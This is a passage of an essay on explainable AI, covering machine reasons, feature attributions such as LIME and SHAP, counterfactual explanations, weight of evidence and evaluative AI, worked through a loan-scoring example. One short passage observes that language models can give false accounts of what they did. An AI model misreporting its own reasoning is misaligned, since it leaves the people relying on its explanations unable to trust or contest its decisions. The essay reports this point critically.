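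Graff's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, extends the argument to moral reasons. Graff takes the idea of a shared "form of life" from Ludwig Wittgenstein, and argues that current and foreseeable AI systems have no moral reasons because they don't share ours. As Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff* summarises it, people can make moral choices because they belong to a community in which they learn from each other and hold each other responsible. Programs can still weigh moral considerations numerically, and Graff designs a formal system for doing so, with weights that a program could learn. But he doesn't think such a program would have reasons of its own, and he expects it to be dependable only in limited domains.

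Semler argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that an entity could respond to moral reasons, and act for them, without being conscious. This removes a common objection to the idea that machines can have reasons, which helps the functional account. But it doesn't answer Graff, because an unconscious system could still lack a place in the community he describes.

### Are people any less opaque?

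The case for machine reasons relies largely on comparing machines with people. Courts accept a judge's stated reasons even though nobody can trace the decision through the judge's neurons. Zerilli argues that a machine that takes over a human job, and is opaque in the same way as a brain, should be held to the same standard as a person unless there is a special reason for a different one. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* discusses a legal version called the universal inscrutability argument, the argument that AI decisions need no more explanation than the law already requires. Critics object that it leaves out the motivating reasons and normative justifications behind decisions.

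Uwe Peters raises a different objection in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. When people explain a decision by giving a reason, they often adjust their later thinking and behaviour to fit it. A loan officer who tells colleagues "I refuse people who have paid late, whatever their postcode" has made a kind of commitment. Even if the statement was a flattering account of the first refusal, the officer now has some incentive to live up to it, and colleagues can complain about lapses. On Peters's view, this self-regulation makes human decisions more transparent than their hidden causes would suggest, and explanation systems for AI have nothing like it.

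A fixed program doesn't need self-discipline to be consistent. The scorecard will treat a late payment tomorrow exactly as it did today. But giving an inaccurate explanation of the program won't change how it works. If the bank tells applicants that the program ignores postcodes, the program will go on adding 10 points for postcode until somebody rewrites it. A person who gives an inaccurate explanation can make it accurate by acting on it afterwards. That gives people some grounds for accepting rough explanations from officials that they shouldn't accept about software.

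In *Living with Uncertainty*, which discusses AI in science, Peters (2024) also argues that explainable AI can provide public justificatory reasons for an opaque system's outputs. The two positions are compatible because grounds for accepting an output needn't be commitments of the system that produced it.

### Looking for reasons inside the network

The arguments so far interpret the network from outside. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, look inside it at what each neuron is a reason to believe. They give every neuron a list of numbers, called its reasons vector, and use it to calculate how strongly the neuron counts for or against any given statement.

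Take a network that reads handwritten digits. The researchers collect a set of images with their correct labels, feed them all to the network, and note the neuron's activation, which is the number it puts out, for each image. That list of activations is the reasons vector. A statement such as "the image shows a 3" corresponds to the set of images for which it is true, called *A*. Each image starts with a probability *b*, for example the same for all. The method multiplies the probability of each image by *e* raised to the power of the neuron's activation on that image, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. This gives new probabilities, *b*\*, and the strength of the reason is half the logarithm of the factor by which the odds of *A* have changed:

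$$\text{strength} = \frac{1}{2}\log\left(\frac{b^{*}(A)\,/\,b^{*}(\text{not-}A)}{b(A)\,/\,b(\text{not-}A)}\right)$$

Suppose there are only four images, two of them 3s, and a neuron has activation 1 on both 3s and −1 on the other two. The odds of a 3 start even. After the update they are *e*² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. Half the natural logarithm of *e*² is 1, so the neuron supports "3" with strength 1. A neuron with the same activation on every image would get a strength of 0. For a group of neurons, the method adds their vectors.

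Hornischer and Leitgeb tried this on LeNet, a classic image network. They trained it to read digits with over 99% accuracy, then calculated the vectors using 1,024 test images. Strengths were low for neurons in the early layers and higher for those in later layers. In the output layer, the neuron for each digit counted strongly for that digit, and the other output neurons counted strongly against it.

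They then tested whether these numbers were related to how the network works. In one test, they used images of a given digit and found the 20 neurons in a late layer that counted most strongly against that digit. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average minus three times its current value. For every digit except 1, this always stopped the network from giving the correct answer. In the other test, they tried to make the network output a particular digit that wasn't in the image. They set each of the 20 neurons that counted most strongly for that digit to its average minus five times its current value. This worked about 60% of the time, except for the digits 3, 4 and 9.

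The 60% result is the more impressive one. A disturbance that large might well make a network misclassify an image whichever neurons it affected, but making the network output one chosen digit out of the nine wrong ones is much harder. The tests are good evidence that the neurons picked out by the strengths have the expected influence on the output.

They may not pick out reasons in the philosophers' sense. Hornischer and Leitgeb say explicitly that they mean epistemic reasons, which are reasons for believing something. The formula measures how much someone who knew the neuron's activations should revise the odds that an image shows a 3. That is evidence, and anyone who agrees with Kearns and Star that reasons *are* evidence may count it as a reason. But it is evidence for the researchers, who choose which images to include, what to record about them and which probabilities to start from.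 Hornischer and Leitgeb mention that they could also have recorded who wrote each digit. If one writer made unusually bold 3s, some neuron's activations would then be evidence that this writer wrote the digit, although that information has never been useful to the network.

The intervention tests show that the neurons also play a causal role, which brings them close to what Baum and colleagues call motivating reasons. The tests don't supply the attitude that Graff finds missing. It also isn't obvious that reasons should add up, since someone who likes both Nutella and pizza may not want a Nutella pizza. In the underlying theory, reasons combine rather like physical forces, which add as vectors, but their strengths generally don't add when measured relative to someone's beliefs.

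### Systems that can argue back

Graff's requirement that somebody be able to answer further "why" questions is hard for a wolf classifier to meet, but a language model can keep answering them. If asked why a late payment matters, it will write about the risk of default, and if asked why that matters, it will write about the bank's duties to savers. The concerns it expresses are recognisable because it learned from text written by people who have them.

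Graff, however, requires *accurate* answers. Sarkar (2024) argued that a language model's "explanations" of its output aren't really explanations, because they don't reflect the mechanical process behind it. That argument would also rule out ordinary human explanations. Mary's statement that she is going to London because John is there doesn't describe her neurons, but it can still be true. A fairer question is whether the considerations in the model's text affected its output in the way the text implies, which takes experiments to find out.

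Zerilli could assume good faith because he was writing about systems too simple to have deceptive motives. That assumption is also weaker for language models, which can produce false accounts of what they did. If a model would defend an approval just as fluently as a refusal, the applicant learns very little from the defence. It is therefore more natural to take the intentional stance towards a language model than towards a risk tool, but the model's stated reasons need more checking.

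Peters's point about self-regulation also needs adjusting. A language model's earlier output is part of the input for its later output, so a reason it generates early in a conversation can constrain what it generates afterwards. This is a little like a person keeping their word, but the constraint normally lasts only while the reason stays in the input. If the bank processes the next applicant in a new session, nothing from the previous session carries over unless the bank adds it. If the model contradicts itself, someone at the bank has to answer for it.

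A language model could still have reasons in a fuller sense than a scorecard does. A scorecard can't respond to the news that a late payment was the bank's mistake, because it has no input for that information. A language model can process that news, along with the two larger loans the applicant has since repaid, and may or may not change its answer. If its decisions changed across many different files in the way its stated grounds imply, it would be a much better example for the functional account than a scorecard is, though Graff could still object that the model belongs to no community that holds it responsible. If it kept refusing the loan after being given the information that the bank had lost the payment, its decision probably wasn't based on the grounds in its paragraph about responsible borrowing.

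## What does a list of influential features explain?

A bank can find out which inputs affected an applicant's score. The result is usually a list, such as "late payment +30, high debt +30, postcode +10". This kind of explanation, called a feature attribution, gives each feature a number for its share in the output. Whether readers can safely treat the largest number as the main reason for the decision depends on how the numbers were calculated, and the two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, calculate them differently.

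### Fitting a simple formula near one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME relies on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply on inputs close to a given case. It only feeds the model inputs and records the outputs, without looking inside the model.

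Suppose a model has classified a book review as positive. LIME breaks the review into parts a person can recognise, in this case words. It makes thousands of copies with some of the words missing and runs the model on each copy. Then it fits a simple formula, a constant plus one number for each word, to match the model's outputs as closely as possible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula uses only a few words so that people can read it, and the numbers attached to those words are the explanation.

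Write *f* for the model, *g* for the simple formula, *x* for the original case and *z* for an altered copy. LIME chooses *g* to make this total as small as it can:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

*D* is the distance between the copy and the original. The width *σ* sets how quickly a copy loses weight as it gets less similar.

The scorecard has only eight possible applicants, so LIME could try them all. Suppose each changed feature cuts an applicant's weight to a quarter of what it was. The best-fitting formula then gives 36 to late payment, 36 to high debt and 10 to postcode. If all eight applicants count equally, the numbers are 30, 30 and 10. As the width shrinks, the first two rise towards 40. The program is the same in every case, and nothing about it determines which width is right.

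With a realistic model, a case has too many possible neighbours to try them all, so LIME takes a random sample, and two runs on the same file can give different lists of influential features. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking the uncertainty introduced when LIME fits its formula. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no faithful simple formula if the model behaves in a complicated way even close to the case.

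### Dividing the score among the features

SHAP applies Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the players. The payout is the difference between the model's output for a given case and a baseline value.

An applicant with none of the three features scores 10 and the refused applicant scores 80, which leaves 70 points to divide among the features. When the features are added one at a time, the postcode adds 10 points wherever it comes. Whichever of the late payment and the debt comes first adds 20, and the other adds 40 because it also brings the extra 20 for the combination. Each comes before the other in three of the six possible orders, so each averages 30 points, and the postcode gets 10.

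The general formula for the share of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the full set of features, *S* is a group that doesn't include *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are present. The bracket is what *i* adds to that group, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly that group comes before *i*. For the late payment, the possible groups are nothing, the debt alone, the postcode alone, and both:

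$$\phi_L = \tfrac{1}{3}(20) + \tfrac{1}{6}(40) + \tfrac{1}{6}(20) + \tfrac{1}{3}(40) = 30$$

Lundberg and Lee prove that among explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The numbers and the starting value must add up to the output. A missing feature must get zero. If the model changes so that, whatever the other inputs are, a feature adds at least as much as before, its number must not fall. LIME with the quarter weights fails the first condition, since its constant and three numbers add up to 79.2 instead of 80. Lundberg and Lee also show that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values if it weights the altered copies in a particular way.

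The proof shows that SHAP is the one correct method for dividing an output into shares among the features. An applicant who wants to know what would happen without the late payment is asking a different question, which those shares don't answer.

### Several numbers for one late payment

Three different numbers correctly describe how much a late payment contributes to the score. Adding it to the blank case raises the score by 20, while removing it from the real case lowers the score by 40. Its Shapley value is 30, though no two applicants in the bank's table who differ only in a late payment have scores 30 points apart.

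| Calculation | Late payment | High debt | Postcode | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the feature to the blank case | 20 | 20 | 10 | How many points would this add for someone with nothing else on file? |
| Remove it from the real case | 40 | 40 | 10 | How many fewer points would this applicant have without it? |
| Shapley value for the score | 30 | 30 | 10 | What is its share of the 70 points above the blank case? |
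| Shapley value for the decision (refuse = 1, approve = 0) | ½ | ½ | 0 | What is its share of the change from approval to refusal? |

The additions in the top row total 50 points, and the removals in the next row total 90. They differ because late payment and debt together add 20 points that belong to neither feature alone. Shapley's method splits these points evenly between the two. A more informative list would give 20 to late payment, 20 to debt, 10 to postcode and a separate 20 to the combination. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the same difficulty in text. When a model checks a claim against a document, its decision may depend on the name "Rodney" appearing in both, and a separate score for each word can't show that. Explanations that score pairs of words can, but 20 features make 190 pairs.

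A feature's number also depends on the starting point. SHAP normally starts from the average output over a set of past cases, not from a blank file. If half of the bank's applicants live in flagged postcodes, and the three features vary independently, the postcode's number drops from 10 to 5. If all the applicants live in flagged postcodes, it drops to zero, though the program still adds 10 points to everyone's score. If the comparison is with the neighbour who has the same debt and postcode but no late payment, the late payment gets all 40 points of the difference. The starting point is the "that" in van Fraassen's question "why this rather than that?", so a list that omits it leaves the question incomplete.

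### The smallest change that would have helped

A counterfactual explanation states which change in the input would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. They wanted explanations that help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, without having to describe the inside of the model. Ideally, the explanation describes the "closest possible world", where the smallest change produces the other outcome.

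Removing either the late payment or the debt brings the refused applicant's score down to 40, and the bank approves. Changing only the postcode leaves a score of 70, and the bank still refuses. The smallest change that reverses the decision is therefore to remove either the late payment or the debt. Adding the postcode to either change is unnecessary, so an explanation of this kind never mentions the postcode.

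That is accurate about the decision, and an applicant who only wants the loan may not need more. But Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that the change that helps someone succeed next time is often not the one that helps them challenge the decision already made. In their example, a firm would have hired a job applicant, Kenji, if he had one more year of experience, which is the smallest change that would have altered the outcome. The firm would also have hired him if he were white, and Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on this fact even though a search for the smallest change leaves it out.

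Checking for such facts is laborious. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man. Only changing both at once would expose this, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of suspect features. A company could also choose whichever true counterfactual suits it best. Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own what-if questions to the model. In the loan example, an applicant who changed the postcode would learn nothing new about its effect if the model returned only "refuse", but would see the score fall from 80 to 70 if it returned the score.

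Wachter and colleagues take their definition from the theory of knowledge, where a fact explains someone's belief if the person would not hold the belief without it. They note that the fact needn't have any real bearing on what the person believes. If someone trusts a stranger because she is a Capricorn, "You wouldn't trust her if she were a Leo" correctly explains the trust but doesn't justify it. Likewise, a counterfactual about a loan program can explain a decision without justifying it.

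### One list, two programs

Suppose another bank uses a rule without the extra term for the combination:

$$\text{score} = 10 + 30L + 30D + 10P$$

The same applicant also scores 80 at this bank, and the Shapley values from the blank case are again 30, 30 and 10. But without the late payment the score is 50, which still means refusal. Two people could receive identical lists from the two banks and have the late payment removed from their records, yet only one of them would get a loan.

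Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a much more general result that covers every attribution method that is both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output at the baseline. It is linear if, when features don't interact, each feature gets the number it would get on its own. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

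The problem is easiest to see with a single feature, such as income. Completeness then forces income's number to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. That subtraction contains no information about whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower this applicant's score. For models with many features, Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can choose any behaviour near the applicant and then adjust the model far away until the attribution comes out at any number one likes. Someone who sees only the number can't tell such models apart. If they use it to judge whether a model behaves in one way or another near the case, then

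$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is how often someone using the attribution detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is how often they correctly report that it is absent. Each is measured on the model for which it is lowest. Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin does equally well.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions might work better on real models. So Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output depended noticeably on the feature. They checked these predictions by changing the feature, typically by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment.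 On tables of data, LIME and methods that measure only the model's sensitivity near the case sometimes did much better. On images, none of the methods clearly beat guessing.

The theorem assumes features with a range of values and a fairly flexible model, so it doesn't apply to a scorecard with three yes/no inputs. SHAP was also built to divide up a model's output among its features, not to predict the effect of small changes, but many people use it to make such predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

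They suggest deciding what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. They calculate that, for a ten-feature model whose output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence over 90% of the time with no false alarms. A bank could easily run its own model that many times, but an applicant would need the bank's permission.

### Methods that disagree

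Different methods answer different questions, so they often produce different lists for the same case. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had often run into disagreements between them. One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted towards or against it.

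Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets, which covered criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that used seven facts about each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked those facts in broadly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more about the loan applicants, who were each described by 20 features. On the news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On the photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings), but Integrated Gradients and another method, SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001.

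Not all of this disagreement is error. On the data about defendants, two methods that measure only the model's local sensitivity agreed closely, as did two that also take account of how large the input is or how far it lies from a baseline. The strong disagreements were between these two groups, as one would expect if they measure different things. But practitioners have no good way to choose between methods. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked how they resolved such conflicts, in 86% of the answers people either described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

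*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) reports an attempt to train models so that the methods agree about them. Agreement may be convenient, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. In the example of the two banks, many analysts could all calculate 30, 30 and 10 without learning which applicant to encourage.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of overlapping features can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose a lender records both late card payments and late phone bills, and nearly everyone who has one has the other. Training might produce a model that relies mostly on the card payments, or an equally accurate one that relies mostly on the phone bills. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to put different features first, so it isn't stable. The alternative is to give up completeness and leave the two features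 unranked, which seems the honest choice when their order depends on an accident of training.

### Testing whether an explanation depends on the model

For image models, attributions usually take the form of a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. If the map for a photo of a bird traces the bird's outline, people tend to find it convincing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a simple edge detector, which uses no information about any model, produces very similar pictures.

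"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. In one, a trained network's parameters are replaced with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, until nothing it learned is left. A map that explains what the network learned should change a great deal. In the other, the labels of the training images are shuffled and a new network is trained until it has memorised over 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

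The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. GradCAM passed both tests, and so did plain gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. The signs of the Integrated Gradients values became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the randomisation began, but the outline of the bird remained visible for much longer, so a person looking at the picture could easily have missed the change.

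A later reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the results of the parameter test depend on the images researchers use. Guided Backpropagation passed on specially built tasks where only one of several objects determined the label. This weakens the case against that method, but it doesn't justify judging maps by eye. Researchers still use the randomisation test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but passing it shows only that an explanation depends on the model in some way. Shapley values for the scorecard would pass easily, since random points would give different shares, but the applicant still wouldn't learn from them what to change.

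### Deletion tests

A deletion test checks a list more directly. If the ranking is correct, removing the top features should change the output more than removing the bottom ones. The scorecard's list does well because removing the late payment lowers the score by 40, while removing the postcode lowers it by 10.

Suppose a program refuses anyone who has either a late payment or high debt. If an applicant has both, deleting one of them doesn't change the decision, so neither seems to matter. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar problem with decision trees, models that work through a series of yes/no questions. A rival method that searched for important words by deleting them one at a time did badly, because removing a single word often had no effect. Deleting features in groups helps, but someone has to choose the groups.

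It is also often unclear what deleting a feature means. Each input in the scorecard can naturally be set to "no", but a sentence with three words missing is strange, and the strangeness itself may affect a language model's output. A test called Remove and Retrain avoids this by retraining the model without the features that an explanation ranks highest. Krishna and colleagues note that this requires access to the model, which the people who need explanations often don't have. Retraining also produces a different model. If late card payments and late phone bills carry the same information, the new model can do just as well with the one that remains, even if the original relied entirely on the other.

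Researchers can test an explanation without deleting features when they already know which features the model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple text classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, and LIME found over 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence about LIME on simple models, but nobody knows which features a large network uses. Sun concludes that no single measure of explanation quality is enough for every task.

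### Can a feature list show that a decision was wrong?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that a list of influential features usually won't help an applicant who suspects a mistake to find it. They count a decision as wrong if the person would have repaid, or if the person's true features don't justify the decision given the risk the bank has chosen to accept.

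Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a *larger* loan would improve an applicant's chances. That seems backwards to the applicant, and it may well be a fault in the model. But Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if the applicant's intuition is correct and the LIME formula fits well, this shows only that the model's estimates are inaccurate somewhere near this case, and nearly every model is inaccurate somewhere.

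Counterfactuals do slightly better. If the program would approve someone almost identical to a refused applicant, and the two should get the same decision, then one of the decisions is wrong, though it might be the approval. Sometimes tiny differences should matter, as when one applicant is 17 and the other is 18. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude much the same about Anchors, a method that finds a set of feature values that almost always determines the decision in similar cases. For the scorecard, Anchors would give a rule such as "late payment and high debt, therefore refuse".

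They recommend three other kinds of evidence. One is proof of an error in the file, such as a late payment by another customer with the same name. Another is information the program never considered, such as the two larger loans the applicant has since repaid. The third is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the bank's training procedure could have produced any of 100 such models, of which 70 refuse this applicant and 30 approve. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person. This doesn't prove the refusal was a mistake, but it would be a good reason for a human to look again.

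The argument is convincing, with one qualification. People often discover that their file is wrong when a list includes the values the program used ("late payment on file: yes"). They can then use the number beside the feature to judge whether the mistake is worth pursuing.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) takes the harsher view that explanations produced after the fact can't support a genuine challenge, because they have no formal relationship to the reasoning behind the output. This is too strong. Anyone with access to the program can check the claim "Without the late payment, the program would have approved you", and if the late payment never happened, that claim gives the applicant most of what they need to challenge the decision.

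Freiesleben and colleagues also deliberately leave aside objections to the grounds of a decision. Kenji, for example, objects that his race made a difference, not that the firm misjudged how well he would do the job. For a complaint like this, one reliable counterfactual may be enough to justify demanding a review.

### From a feature to a reason

A charity that used a bank's calculation to choose whom to invite for debt advice would get the same list of influential features as the bank. So the list can't explain why a late payment is a reason to refuse someone.

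To turn "late payment +30" into a normative reason, the bank has to add that the payment really was late and that a late payment counts against lending to this person. The second claim needs support from outside the program, such as evidence that people who have paid late default more often, together with a view about whether it is fair to hold that against them. To claim that it was *right* to refuse, the bank also has to weigh things that have no number in the list, such as the two repaid loans.

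A list of features needs different additions to give a motivating reason. Even on Baum and colleagues' loose account, the bank would have to show how the late payment combines with debt, which can't be seen from a single averaged number. Graff holds that no amount of detail about the program would be enough. Lenders' notices of the main factors behind a refusal usually fall well short of either standard.

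The lists are still useful to people who build models, who mostly need to notice when something is wrong rather than to get reasons from the model. Even a rough list can be very effective for this. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME exposed a problem that the accuracy figure didn't show. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and happened to appear almost entirely in the atheist group.

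LIME's developers deliberately built a wolf classifier that relied on snow in the background, to find out whether people would notice. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its classifications, two of which were wrong. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing the image patches LIME highlighted, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students had all studied machine learning and the fault was unusually blatant, so loan officers might not do as well with a subtler one.

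The use of postcode is the kind of fault an auditor would want to find, because in a segregated city a postcode can stand in for race. The smallest-change counterfactual and the list of shares in the decision both omit it, but the list of shares in the score includes it at 10 points, which should prompt some questions. If everyone in the comparison group lived in a flagged area, an auditor would see only "postcode: 0" and have no reason to ask them.

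## What does showing the supporting evidence explain?

Instead of a list of features, a bank could send the rejected applicant a copy of the payment record with the note "We refused your application on this evidence." The bank would be claiming that the record supports the decision, because people who have paid late are more likely to default. It would also be claiming that its program relied on the record.

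Anyone with the record and some figures on past borrowers can check whether the record supports the decision, without knowing anything about the program. The record would support the decision equally well if the bank had decided by tossing a coin. Finding out whether the program relied on the record requires information about the program, which the record doesn't contain.

### How strongly does a late payment count?

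The statistician I. J. Good popularised a measure of support called the weight of evidence. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, adapted it to explain the outputs of machine-learning models. It compares how probable some evidence *e* would be if a hypothesis *h* were true with how probable it would be if *h* were false:

$$\text{weight}(h:e) = \log_2 \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not-}h)}$$

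Evidence that is equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true has a weight of zero. Evidence with a positive weight supports the hypothesis, and evidence with a negative weight counts against it. With base-2 logarithms, weight is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the odds that the hypothesis is true.

Suppose 40% of the bank's past defaulters had a late payment on file when they applied, and only 10% of those who repaid did. The ratio is 4, so a late payment is 2 bits of evidence for default. To turn this into a risk, the bank also needs to know how common default is. If 10% of all borrowers default, the odds start at 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, or a risk of about 31%. Counting borrowers gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 borrowers, 100 default, and 40 of them had a late payment on file. The other 900 repay, and 90 of them had one. So 40 of the 130 borrowers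 with a late payment default, or about 31%.

The late payment triples the risk of default, but more than two thirds of people with that record still repay. At a bank where only 1% of borrowers default, the same 2 bits would raise the risk to about 4%. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show the starting odds separately because people tend to neglect them. When they tested their tool with ten machine-learning practitioners, seven struggled with the idea of a prior probability, though they could still use the tool to answer questions about a model.

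Weights add up only under certain conditions. Suppose high debt is twice as common among defaulters (50%) as among repayers (25%), which gives it a weight of 1 bit. If debt and late payment are independent within each group, adding this to the 2 bits for late payment gives 3 bits and a risk of 47%. But if everyone who pays late also has high debt, learning about a late payer's debt adds nothing, and the risk stays at 31%. The general solution is to weigh each piece of evidence given the pieces already counted. This takes more data, and the weight of each piece can depend on the order in which the pieces are counted.

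It also matters which claim the evidence supports. The 2 bits support the claim that the applicant will default, which is different from the claim that the bank ought to refuse. When Alvarez-Melis and colleagues explain a model whose workings they can't see, they estimate the weights from the model's predictions instead of the true outcomes. A weight of 2 bits for "refuse" would then mean that late payments are four times as common among the people the program refuses as among those it approves.

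That is closer to a claim about the program, but it doesn't establish that the program relied on the late payment. If late payers mostly live in flagged postcodes, flagged postcodes will also be more common among refused applicants. Considered alone, a flagged postcode will then get a positive weight, even though it never decides a case under the scorecard's rule.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

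Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes "evaluative AI", in which systems often stop recommending decisions and instead offer evidence for and against each option. He asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always announces the right answer and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller polled the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

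Miller argues that a recommendation with an explanation is a kind of advocacy, since it gives evidence for the machine's choice and against the others. He says people tend either to fixate on that choice or to ignore it, and many don't pay enough attention to the explanation for it to help. He also argues that experts use intuition to narrow the options to a few, and then test those. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on a first diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who did best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

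In Miller's example, a system for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding count for it, and that its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can do the same for the other two diagnoses. For the loan, an officer might see the late payment and the debt under "refuse", and the two larger loans the applicant has since repaid under "lend".

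Leaving the decision to the loan officer largely avoids the question of what the system relied on. The system has no decision of its own to explain, so the evidence it shows only has to be about the applicant. But a model still has to work out which facts suggest the applicant will default, and how strongly, so an officer who can't check this is still trusting the model.

Miller recommends the approach for fairly important decisions that people make infrequently and have to answer for. He admits that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more work.

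### Does it improve decisions?

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran the first controlled comparison. They asked 302 people to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. One group saw the model's prediction and the weights of evidence for it. Another saw those weights but not the prediction. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction.

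The people who saw evidence for all three prices gave slightly better probability estimates than the other groups. They agreed with the model 53% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 74% in the group that saw its prediction, but they also disagreed with it more often when it was right (24% compared with 18%).

However, the researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, so resisting the model was more useful than it would normally be. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right more than about three times in four, the recommendations would probably have produced more correct answers. Evidence can also mislead without any recommendation. For one house, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price, and everyone who saw the full evidence in a follow-up study chose medium, but the house was in the high band.

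*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, and were paid for accuracy. Their score was the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth, so lower is better, and always answering "50%" would score 0.25. The average score was 0.23 for people who could open evidence for and against, 0.20 for people with no help, and 0.17 for people who saw only the model's estimate, but these differences could easily have been chance. Only 57 of the 91 people who could open the evidence did so in every round.

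The "evidence" in that experiment was a set of SHAP values sorted into two columns, so participants were reading a feature attribution. This probably isn't why the evidence failed to help, because the model was a logistic regression, and Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that attributions and weights of evidence are effectively the same for such models. They can differ for a neural network.

Accuracy may be the wrong thing to look at, according to Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. They then separated how well people could tell real themes from false ones from how much evidence people wanted before saying yes. If *H* is the share of real themes that someone detects, *F* is the share of absent themes that they wrongly report, and *Z* converts a share into standard deviations,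 the two measures are

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[Z(H) + Z(F)\bigr]$$

For example, someone who detects 69% of real themes and reports 31% of absent ones has the same *d′* as someone who detects 50% and reports 16%. The first person just says yes more readily, and so has a lower *c*.

Overall accuracy was similar in every group. But people who received recommendations said yes on weaker evidence than people working alone, and this shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as those working alone, but they took 49 seconds per decision, compared with 29 for people who got a recommendation without an explanation. Knowing more about the subject helped people detect themes but didn't prevent the shift.

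The shift may not have done any harm. People working alone were very reluctant to say yes, so the recommendations moved them towards the middle. A shift like this would matter much more in lending or policing, because wrongly saying yes and wrongly saying no hurt different people.

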